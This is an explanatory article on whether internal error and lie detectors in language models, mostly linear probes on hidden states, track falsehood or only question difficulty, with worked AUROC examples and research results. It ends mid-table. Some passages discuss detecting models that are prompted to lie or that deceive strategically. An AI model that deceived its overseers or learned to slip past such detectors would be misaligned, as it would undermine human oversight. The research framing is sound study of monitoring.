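# Do internal error detectors in language models measure falsehood or question difficulty?

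## What is an internal error detector, and what might it be measuring?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes give wrong answers, and these often read just like right ones. An internal error detector is a tool for catching such errors. It converts numbers that the model computes while reading or writing a text into a score for how likely the text is to be wrong, false or dishonest. Most of these detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on these internal numbers without changing the model.

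Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study image-recognition networks, and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists more recent practical uses, including detecting deception, flagging high-stakes conversations and monitoring live systems for misuse. Probes are attractive because they require little extra computation, since the model already computes the numbers they use.

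It is less clear what error detectors measure. Models make more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, and more about obscure towns than about Paris. A score that only tracked difficulty or obscurity would therefore catch a good share of errors without measuring whether a particular answer was true. Difficulty and obscurity are confounds, which means they vary with the label and a detector can use them instead of the label.

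### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through processing stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A small model might have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, so a sentence of 20 tokens produces 640 hidden states. Each hidden state draws only on the tokens up to that point.

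Building a probe requires labelled examples. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and let it answer freely. They compared each reply with the reference answer ("Hartford") and labelled it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, dropping refusals. They then chose one layer and one token position and saved the hidden state h there for each remaining reply.

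The next step is to fit the probe. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, together forming the weight vector w, plus a single constant b. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For example, a toy hidden state of three numbers might be h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = 0.1. Multiplying the matching entries of h and w gives 1.6, −0.3 and −0.5, which sum to 0.8. Adding b gives 0.9, and the sigmoid of 0.9 is about 0.71. Training adjusts w and b so that correct replies score as close to 1 as possible and wrong ones as close to 0. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio pointed out, so training cannot get stuck on a suboptimal solution.

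We can also picture w as a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the score as how far a hidden state lies along it. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found their direction without gradual fitting. They subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for correct answers. About 160 trivia questions were enough for robust performance, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

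The probe then scores questions that were not used to train it. Training data can easily leak into the test set. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that results in an earlier paper were too high because a random split had put examples built from the same item in both the training and test sets.

### How AUROC works

A detector's score, such as 0.71, only becomes a verdict of right or wrong once someone chooses a threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector's performance without one. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random correct case above a random wrong one.

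Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, with ties counting as half, so here it is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every correct answer above every wrong one gets 1.0.

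AUROC depends only on the order of a detector's scores, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still classify answers poorly at a badly chosen cutoff. AUROC is nonetheless the usual measure in this field. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 methods for detecting hallucinations (wrong or unsupported output presented as fact), uses it as the main measure.

### Wrong answers, false statements and lies

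Papers on "truthfulness" or "hallucination" detection use different labels. Orgad and colleagues labelled wrong answers, counting any error by the model as a hallucination, including factual mistakes and failures of common sense. Other researchers label statements, often sentences that came from a person or a table and that the model only read. A third group labels lies. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false.

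Which of these labels apply to a false sentence depends on how it was produced. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it represents that as true, it has given a wrong answer but has not lied. If it represents Canberra as the capital but names Sydney because the prompt told it to deceive, it has lied. If a researcher types the sentence for the model to read, the statement is false but the model has made no error.

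Lies are the hardest of the three to label, because the label depends on what the model represents as true. Researchers usually work around this by first asking the model a question without any pressure to deceive. *Did you lie?* kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and then prompted it to lie about them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) similarly counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

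Role-play is hard to classify under these definitions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a model playing a flat-earther as lying when it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. Cooney and colleagues are more cautious, because role-play might lead a model to adopt the false belief, in which case it isn't lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) has a narrower target, strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and statements the model knows are false but makes without intending to deceive.

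Detectors also differ in when they read the model's hidden state. Some read it at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and others read it during or after the answer. Orgad and colleagues tested probes on several models. In one of them, Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the token containing the answer. The state at the end of the question is the same whatever answer follows, so if the model answers a question once correctly and once incorrectly, a probe reading that state must give both answers the same score. Its AUROC of 0.76 therefore cannot come from checking answers. Orgad and colleagues took the early signal to reflect the model's general ability to answer the question.

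### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

Much of this research goes back to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Despite the title, they labeled statements as true or false and did not test whether a model was being dishonest. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took a true statement from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by substituting the value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34").

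Azaria and Mitchell ran each statement through a language model and gave the hidden state at the final word to a classifier. The classifier was a small neural network with three layers, so it was more flexible than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to keep it from learning the test topic's vocabulary. Using the language model's best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. Prompting OPT-6.7b to judge whether the statements were true, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%.

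"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" concluded that language models have an internal representation of whether a statement is accurate, and that this representation is very different from the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Some good examples support the second claim. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates", while the classifier scored the first sentence at 0.03 and the second at 0.62.

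The first half is harder to establish. Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random and found that accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 62.5%, so the classifier was not simply memorising. But a classifier that used any real regularity in the data would also pass this check, and randomly swapping a fact tends to make a sentence implausible as well as false. More generally, Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that a successful probe shows a correlation between hidden states and a property but does not show whether the model uses that property.

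Some of Azaria and Mitchell's own results point the same way. They had OPT-6.7b write 245 sentences, of which human judges marked just under half as true. The classifier called about 70% of them true. Its accuracy at the best layer was only 64%, though the AUROC was 0.76, and moving the cutoff raised accuracy to 71%. Azaria and Mitchell remarked that the classifier may be calling any sentence that seems plausible true. Unfamiliar wording seems to have mattered too: "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which they labelled true, scored 0.05. Accuracy with LLaMA 2-7b was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. They attributed the gap to how much text about each topic was in the model's training data.

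### What the score might follow

Seven candidates for what these detectors measure come up repeatedly in the research. One is falsity itself. A detector that measured any of the other six instead would, in some recognisable case, be wrong about whether an answer is false.

| Candidate | What it is | A case that would mislead the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Whether this particular answer or statement is untrue | – |
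| Difficulty | How likely people, or this model, are to get the question wrong | A right answer to a hard question |
| Confidence | How much probability the model gives its answer, or how consistently it repeats it | A misconception the model repeats every time |
| Familiarity | How strongly the model recognises the person, place or topic | A false claim about a celebrity |
| Length | How long the reply is | A long, correct proof |
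| Plausibility | How likely the sentence is as a piece of ordinary text | A true but surprising fact |
| Instruction or role | Whether the text fits what the prompt told the model to do or be | A true answer that disobeys an instruction |

The properties a detector might be measuring overlap heavily. Questions about obscure subjects are usually hard, and hard questions usually lead to low confidence. Kirin observes that long solutions and low-confidence solutions are wrong more often, so either length or confidence could serve as a simple error detector. Kirin compares a detector that measures difficulty to a teacher who predicts failure on every hard problem without looking at the student's work, and is often right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the direction that predicted correct answers also correlated with whether a model replied "I don't know", which they interpret as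 a sign that it captures confidence.

Instructions and roles matter most for lie detectors, because researchers usually get a model to lie by asking it to. In the first version of von Klinski and colleagues' dataset, true answers always came under an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones under a persona such as a conspiracy theorist, so the prompt alone predicted the label perfectly. They made a second version to remove this correlation.

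The rule used to label the data can be a confound. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of detectors for answers that a source text does not support, acknowledges that its training and test data were labelled using the same convention. A good test score therefore cannot show whether a detector tracks support in the source or only the annotators' convention.

### A detector that never reads the answer

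A hypothetical detector gives each answer a score equal to the share of earlier attempts on which the model got that question right, so it measures only question difficulty. It flags any answer that scores under 0.5. Below are eight invented answers.

| Question | Model's answer | Correct? | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Yes | 0.99 | Pass |
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Shakespeare | Yes | 0.98 | Pass |
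| How many legs does a spider have? | Eight | Yes | 0.96 | Pass |
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Venus | No | 0.93 | Pass |
| When did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas? | 1506 | No | 0.35 | Flag |
| What is the capital of Palau? | Koror | No | 0.30 | Flag |
| Which element has atomic number 71? | Lutetium | Yes | 0.20 | Flag |
| Who won the 1908 Olympic marathon? | Dorando Pietri | No | 0.15 | Flag |

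The answer "lutetium" is correct, but the detector flags it because the model usually gets that question wrong. This is a hard-but-correct answer. The detector also passes the wrong answer "Venus" with a score of 0.93, and the score would be the same if the model had said "Mercury."

Yet the detector seems to perform well. Six of its eight classifications are right, and the correct answer outranks the wrong one in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.81. That is within the range of 0.71 to 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues' trained probes scored on real trivia questions.

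A perfect falsity detector would disagree with this one on just two rows, Venus and lutetium. Ordinary test sets are similarly lopsided, with most right answers coming from easy questions and most wrong answers from hard ones. The two detectors therefore agree on most rows, and both score well on average. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a score has an AUROC of 0.9 over the combined answers to two questions but 0.5 within each question. Testing on new questions does not help if they have the same mix. Training on such a mix can also produce a detector that tracks difficulty, since fitting favours whatever direction separates the labels. The same argument applies to other properties, such as length or familiarity.

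A real probe with an AUROC of 0.85 might therefore track falsity, difficulty or some blend of the two. How much this matters depends on the use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that lie detectors can serve as one auditing tool among several from a "strong hope" that they can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A correlate of lying can be good enough for the weak hope. Similarly, a company could use the difficulty detector as it stands to send hard questions to a human expert, but not to stop false answers from reaching its customers, because it would let the Venus answer through every time.

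## Can errors be predicted before the model has answered?

The hypothetical detector in the last section scored questions and ignored answers. A real probe also has only the question to work from if it uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Such probes predict errors well above chance on many kinds of question, so a detector can perform well without access to an answer.

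Researchers train these probes in the usual way, on whether the answer that the model goes on to give is right or wrong.

### From trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They found each model's direction using trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to five other sets of questions. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

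| Questions | Typical task | AUROC of the trivia direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Answer a general-knowledge question | 0.73–0.83 |
| Cities | Name the country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Notable people | Give a person's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 |
| Simple arithmetic | Add two numbers | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic medals | Name the country that won an event | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | Solve a school word problem in several steps | 0.50–0.60 |

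The trivia direction transferred well to cities, birth years and simple sums, less well to medals, and hardly at all to the word problems in GSM8K. A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified about 66% of those problems correctly, against 50% for the trivia direction, so the hidden states do carry some information about whether the model will fail on them. Because that information lies along a different direction, the trivia probe does not measure the chance of failure in general.

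A classifier given only the text of the question outperformed the direction on trivia for five of the six models, but mostly did worse on the other datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take its weaker results there as evidence that the direction captures something about the model and not just the wording of questions. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. Stated confidence was usually a worse predictor than the direction, although for the largest model it scored 0.91 on simple arithmetic, compared with 0.84 for the direction.

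In individual cases, the detector seems to measure question difficulty. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, while 1948 for the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. The model put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892, ten years too late, and that answer had one of the highest scores among the wrong ones.

### Human difficulty and model difficulty

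A question that is hard for people need not be hard for a model. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings from the end of the prompt. For problems from the AMC, a series of American school mathematics competitions, the ratings come from item response theory. This method from educational testing estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form:

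chance of a correct answer = sigmoid(ability − difficulty).

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it.

Lugoloobi and Russell evaluated their probes with rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same questions. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The best probes reached 0.88 on AMC problems, 0.81 on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, and 0.58 on GSM8K.

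The AMC and Codeforces ratings come from human contestants, while the GSM8K ratings come from the results of many language models. Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode human difficulty more strongly than model-derived difficulty. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two kinds of rating cover different questions. GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, which probably leaves less variation for a probe to detect. The GSM8K ratings also average over many models, so they may not reflect how hard a problem is for any one model.

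Some evidence suggests that the difficulty direction affects what a model does. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the hidden states of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along this direction while it worked. Shifting them towards "easy" raised the model's accuracy and reduced repetitive output. It also made the model write more code, so the accuracy gain may have come from a change of method.

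A similar experiment gave mixed results. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) behind the signal. They turned selected heads up or down and measured the change in predicted difficulty. In two models, turning up the "easy" heads and turning down the "hard" ones lowered predicted difficulty more than doing the same to random heads, but in Qwen2.5-7B the random heads had the larger effect.

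In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) removed the confound in the earlier comparison by getting both kinds of rating for the same AMC problems. They measured model difficulty as the share of attempts the model got right, using 50 attempts per problem for two Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They compared the probes with two baselines that used only the question. One used its length, and the other used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones.

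| Predictor | Rank correlation with human difficulty | Rank correlation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Words in the question (TF-IDF) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |

Human difficulty is easier to predict here too. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate, which may lower the GPT-OSS scores, but the Qwen models still reached only 0.64 with 50 attempts. Much of the information that predicts human difficulty seems to be in the problems' vocabulary, since TF-IDF alone scores 0.72 or higher.

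The probes for model difficulty nonetheless predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the human ratings did. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from GPT-OSS's own results, but it still shows that they capture more than human difficulty.

### Simple features of the prompt

Probes applied to the prompt also predict whether a model will write working code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested one model with 4 billion parameters on 444 programming tasks. The model solved about 40% of them on the first attempt, and a probe on the final prompt token predicted success with an AUROC of 0.88.

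Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco removed the effect of length. Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each number in the hidden state to predict it from the prompt's length, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on what was left. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.84, while prompt length alone gave 0.66.

This shows that the probe does more than measure length, but length is a weak stand-in for difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used tasks from the same benchmark, LiveCodeBench, to predict whether any of five attempts would pass. Their probe scored 0.91 for one small coding model, and TF-IDF scored 0.86. For another model, TF-IDF did slightly better than the probe, scoring 0.83 to its 0.81. A probe that beats a length baseline may therefore still be little better than a predictor based on the words of the question.

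In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), small models wrote the conclusions of logic problems. Four simple features of each problem, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new problems better than any probe of the hidden state before the model answered.

### When models reason for longer

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and GPT-OSS can do so at low, medium or high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that as effort rose, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate on AMC problems fell from 0.58 to 0.50 and then 0.40. They also trained probes to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right. With more effort, their average AUROC across three mathematics datasets fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy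 on the largest dataset rose from 87% to 92%.

The fall in the average is not very reliable, because most of it comes from one small test set. The AUROC stayed at about 0.85 on MATH, the largest dataset, and fell from 0.77 to 0.68 on GSM8K. It fell most, from 0.73 to 0.38, on problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The AIME set has only 30 questions, and the model solves over 90% of such problems at high effort, so the score depends on a handful of wrong answers. Without the AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

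Lugoloobi and colleagues report that a small neural network recovers some of the lost signal at high effort, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. But this advantage comes entirely from the same 30 AIME questions, because the network did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

The AMC test set, with 2,975 problems, gives better evidence that prediction gets harder. AUROC there fell from 0.79 to 0.69. One likely reason is that the outcome depends more on what the model does after the prompt ends. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens can make or catch a mistake that could not have been predicted from the prompt's hidden state. The model also succeeds more often at high effort, and five attempts are too few to distinguish a problem it solves 90% of the time from one it always solves.

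Human difficulty stayed easy to predict at every level of effort, with rank correlations of 0.83 or 0.84. GPT-OSS also wrote more on problems that people find hard, even ones it could reliably solve. The correlation between human difficulty and the probe's predictions of model difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. Human ratings thus predict a model's failures less well as the model improves. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) similarly found that difficulty was no easier to predict from the prompts of reasoning models than from those of comparable ordinary ones.

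### What the answer adds

Orgad and colleagues' trivia probe on Mistral-7b-instruct predicted errors better when it was read at the answer, but about three quarters of its total advantage over guessing was already present before the model answered.

The gain was smaller still on multiple-choice questions. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared probes applied before and after the model generated one token, using four sizes of Qwen3.5. They tested base versions, trained only to continue text, and instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests.

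| Study and task | Before the answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Yeom and colleagues, multiple choice, instruction-tuned models | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Yeom and colleagues, multiple choice, base models | 0.722 | 0.752 |

Most of the gain in the base models came from one of the four sizes. Multiple-choice questions may also understate how much the answer improves error prediction, because the options are already in the prompt and the model can select one before it writes anything. With an open question, more of the answer is determined during writing, which is consistent with the larger gain on trivia.

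A detector's design can matter as much as whether it is applied before or after the answer. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trained them together with a linear probe. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, GSM8K and medical exam questions. Their detector, applied before the answer, beat an ordinary probe applied after the answer in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. However, the added vectors change the model's computation, so the method does more than read what the model had already computed.

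Kirin chose a point in between, reading hidden states 48 tokens into the model's reasoning, usually before it had stated an answer.

### What a probe can find in the prompt

A probe that reads only the prompt has no written answer to check for falsehood, but the answer may already be determined. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a single linear step converts the prompt's last hidden state into the scores for the first answer token. If the answer is one word, that state may already contain it. When a model always picks the most probable next token, as in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, the prompt fixes the whole answer.

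So a probe could in principle respond to a mistake the model is about to make, even though it cannot tell apart different answers to the same prompt.

A simpler possibility is that the probe detects whether the model has the knowledge the question requires. If a model has a strong association between Palau and its capital, it will probably answer correctly, and a probe could detect that association without any check on the answer. This would explain why the trivia direction transfers to cities and birth years. It would also explain why it fails on word problems, where a model can have every fact it needs and still make a mistake while working out the answer.

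Detectors that read hidden states after the answer can also use information from the question, because those states draw on the question's tokens. A high score after the answer is therefore weak evidence that a detector has assessed the answer. It needs to be compared with the same method's score at the end of the prompt. Even if the score is higher after the answer, the improvement might come from a clearer signal of the model's confidence.

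### Routing questions and allocating samples

Some decisions have to be made before there is an answer, and for these a difficulty signal is what the user needs. One is routing, which means choosing which of several models should handle a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each option and sent each question to the option with the highest value of

p − λc,

where p is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The options were two models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort.

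On the 5,000 test problems in MATH, GPT-OSS at high effort solved 92.0% for $40.00. The router matched this for about 70% less. GPT-OSS at medium effort is a more sensible fixed choice to compare against. It solved 91.4% for $11.78, while the router's nearest setting solved 91.7% for $10.35, a saving of about 12%. When cost was ignored, the router solved more problems than any single option, 93.0% for $28.37. With perfect knowledge of which options would succeed, it would have solved 95.7% for $6.37, so better probes could still help a good deal.

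Routing helps little when one cheap model is already good enough. On GSM8K, the best single model solved 94.5% of the problems for $0.43, while the router solved 94.6% for $0.55.

Simple classifiers seem to be enough to predict errors before a model answers. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that they can be competitive with more complex routers when they use hidden states from the end of the prompt. *LLM Router* (2026) uses one open model's hidden states to predict whether a different model will answer correctly.

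Difficulty can also determine how many times a model should attempt a question. Self-consistency, which samples many answers and picks the most common one, wastes computation on easy questions. Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, trained a probe to separate the easiest and hardest levels of MATH problems. If the probe rates a question as easier than the dataset's average, the model answers once. Otherwise it keeps sampling until enough of its recent answers agree.

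With Gemma3-4B, Yoon and colleagues' method cut the average number of samples per problem on 500 MATH problems by 87%, from 40 to 5.2. Accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary self-consistency. Only part of the reduction comes from the probe, because an existing method that stops once the answers agree needed 10.6 samples and had the same accuracy as ordinary self-consistency. On 30 AIME problems from 2024, their method used about half the usual samples and solved three problems instead of four.

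## Why can a high score come from question difficulty alone?

Probes that read only the prompt, not the answer, reach respectable AUROCs because of how researchers usually compute the AUROC. They pool the answers to many questions and check how often the detector ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. In most of these comparisons the two answers belong to different questions, so a detector can do well just by ranking the questions by difficulty.

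### Splitting the pairs

An AUROC over answers to many questions is a pooled score. A within-question score uses only pairs in which both answers respond to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. A between-question score uses all the other pairs. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, relates the three as follows, and Zhou and colleagues use the same equation:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC.

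Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. (It has nothing to do with the λ in the routing formula above.)

The equation is exact for any detector and any set of answers because of how the AUROC is calculated. Each correctly ranked pair scores one point, each tie scores half a point, and the pooled AUROC is the total score divided by the number of pairs. Each pair involves either one question or two, so the total score is the sum of the scores from these two groups. Dividing each group's score by its own number of pairs gives the two AUROCs on the right, and λ and 1 − λ are the groups' shares of the pairs.

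In the two-question example from Zhou and colleagues, a model answers each question ten times, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A detector scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0. Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs.

| Correct answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Points |
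|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. The last two rows contain the same-question pairs, so λ is 18/100, or 0.18, and the within-question AUROC is 9/18, or 0.5. The between-question AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99. Putting these into the equation gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.99 ≈ 0.90, which matches the pooled AUROC.

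A detector whose score depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. It gives every answer to a question the same score, so every same-question pair is a tie, which AUROC counts as half. This is true of a probe on the last token of the prompt and of a classifier that uses the question's words, however well they predict errors.

Bulut notes that the standard design in this field has only one answer per question. There are then no same-question pairs, so λ is zero and the pooled score equals the between-question score. Suppose the example had ten easy questions and ten hard ones, each answered once, and the model got nine of the easy ones and one of the hard ones right. The detector would still have an AUROC of 0.90, but without same-question pairs we could not see that it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

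Collecting more answers to each question allows a within-question score to be computed, but it barely changes the pooled score. If all questions have the same number of answers, λ, the share of pairs that compare answers to the same question, is at most 1 divided by the number of questions. With 500 questions, at least 99.8% of pairs compare answers to different questions, whether the model answers each question twice or a thousand times.

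The score that difficulty alone can produce depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If a model's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 over a large set of questions, a detector that scored each answer by its question's success rate would have an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. A set of mostly very easy and very hard questions would give a higher score, as in the example.

A high between-question score does not prove that a detector measures difficulty, though, since a perfect falsity detector would have one too.

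Medical statisticians face a similar problem. If a disease and a substance in the blood both become more common with age, a test for the substance will separate patients from healthy people in a mixed-age group, even if it is useless among people of the same age. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* describes measures that account for variables such as age.

Some recent work on language models takes similar precautions. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports both pooled and within-problem scores for detectors of faulty code, and treats the difference as the part of the pooled score that comes from ranking problems against each other. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) computes a separate AUROC for each of four groups of questions and averages them. This removes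 the effect of differences in difficulty between groups, but not within them.

### Certainty within and between questions

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of score for token-level certainty, which is how strongly a model favours some next tokens over others. It comes directly from the model's token probabilities, so it needs no trained probe. Their main measure, the logit gap, is the log probability of the most probable token minus that of the twentieth most probable. They averaged it over all tokens in a reply.

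The experiment used five open reasoning models, 60 AIME problems and 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Each model answered each question 512 times. The table gives AUROCs for the logit gap, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Within question | Between questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
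| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

The pooled scores are almost identical to the between-question scores because, on average, 99% of the pairs compare answers to different questions. Gemma 4 26B has a pooled score of 0.763, but its within-question score is at chance. The between-question score was also higher than the within-question score with three other measures of certainty. This held in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, and the difference was clear in 47.

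The within-question figures depend somewhat on how they are averaged. The table counts every pair equally, so questions with a fairly even mix of right and wrong answers have the most influence. When Zhou and colleagues gave every question equal weight instead, the average rose from 0.583 to 0.615, and Gemma 4 26B's score from 0.498 to 0.568.

Part of the gap also comes from comparing different sets of questions. A question that a model always gets right contributes to between-question pairs but never to within-question ones. To check how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues measured the chance that, of two questions with different success rates, the one with the higher rate also has the higher average certainty. This was 0.740 over all questions but 0.666 over questions with both right and wrong answers. The remaining advantage over the within-question score of 0.615 was 0.051, with a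 95% interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.007 to 0.112. Much of the between-question advantage therefore comes from questions that a model always or never gets right.

The two kinds of information also appear at different points in a reply. Certainty over the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions nearly as well as certainty over the whole reply (0.723 compared with 0.740). But its within-question AUROC was 0.500, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Certainty over the last 1,000 tokens had a within-question AUROC of 0.626.

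Zhou and colleagues built a sampling method around this difference. Early certainty determines how many answers the model gives to a question, and late certainty determines how much each answer counts in a vote. The method averaged 79.5% accuracy and generated 82% fewer tokens than an ordinary majority vote over 256 answers, which averaged 78.7%. Most of this saving does not require a certainty score, since an ordinary vote over 32 answers used even fewer tokens and scored 78.3%. The gain in accuracy came mainly from weighting the vote, because the same early allocation with an ordinary vote scored 78.4%. Even a weak within-question signal can therefore help choose among answers.

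### Early signs of success

Bulut's study concerns a stronger claim, that a model's hidden states can be used to predict early in its reasoning whether the attempt will succeed. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe applied four tokens into the reasoning, and interpreted this result as a form of internal self-assessment. The study used 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, with one model answer per problem.

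Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model in David's study, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a score based only on the label "easy" or "hard" would have an AUROC of about 0.77. David's probe scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, so it captured more than the label. However, problems within each group also vary in difficulty. David compared the probe with the length of the reasoning so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token, which together reached at most 0.59. The study did not compare it with a predictor that used the question.

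Bulut tested whether signals from early in a reply add anything to such a predictor, and pre-registered the test by fixing the method and the criterion for success before seeing the results. The test used two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, with each parameter stored in four bits to save memory. The data came from 89 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty, 17 of which Bulut kept for the final test.

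The question-only baseline used a problem's official difficulty level, its topic and five simple counts, such as the number of characters and the number of numerals. It also included which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 summaries of the model's first 512 tokens of output. Some described its uncertainty about the next token, and others described how much its hidden states changed from one token to the next. The addition counted as a success only if the 95% interval for the gain in AUROC was entirely above zero.

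| Outcome to predict | Question only | With early signals | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
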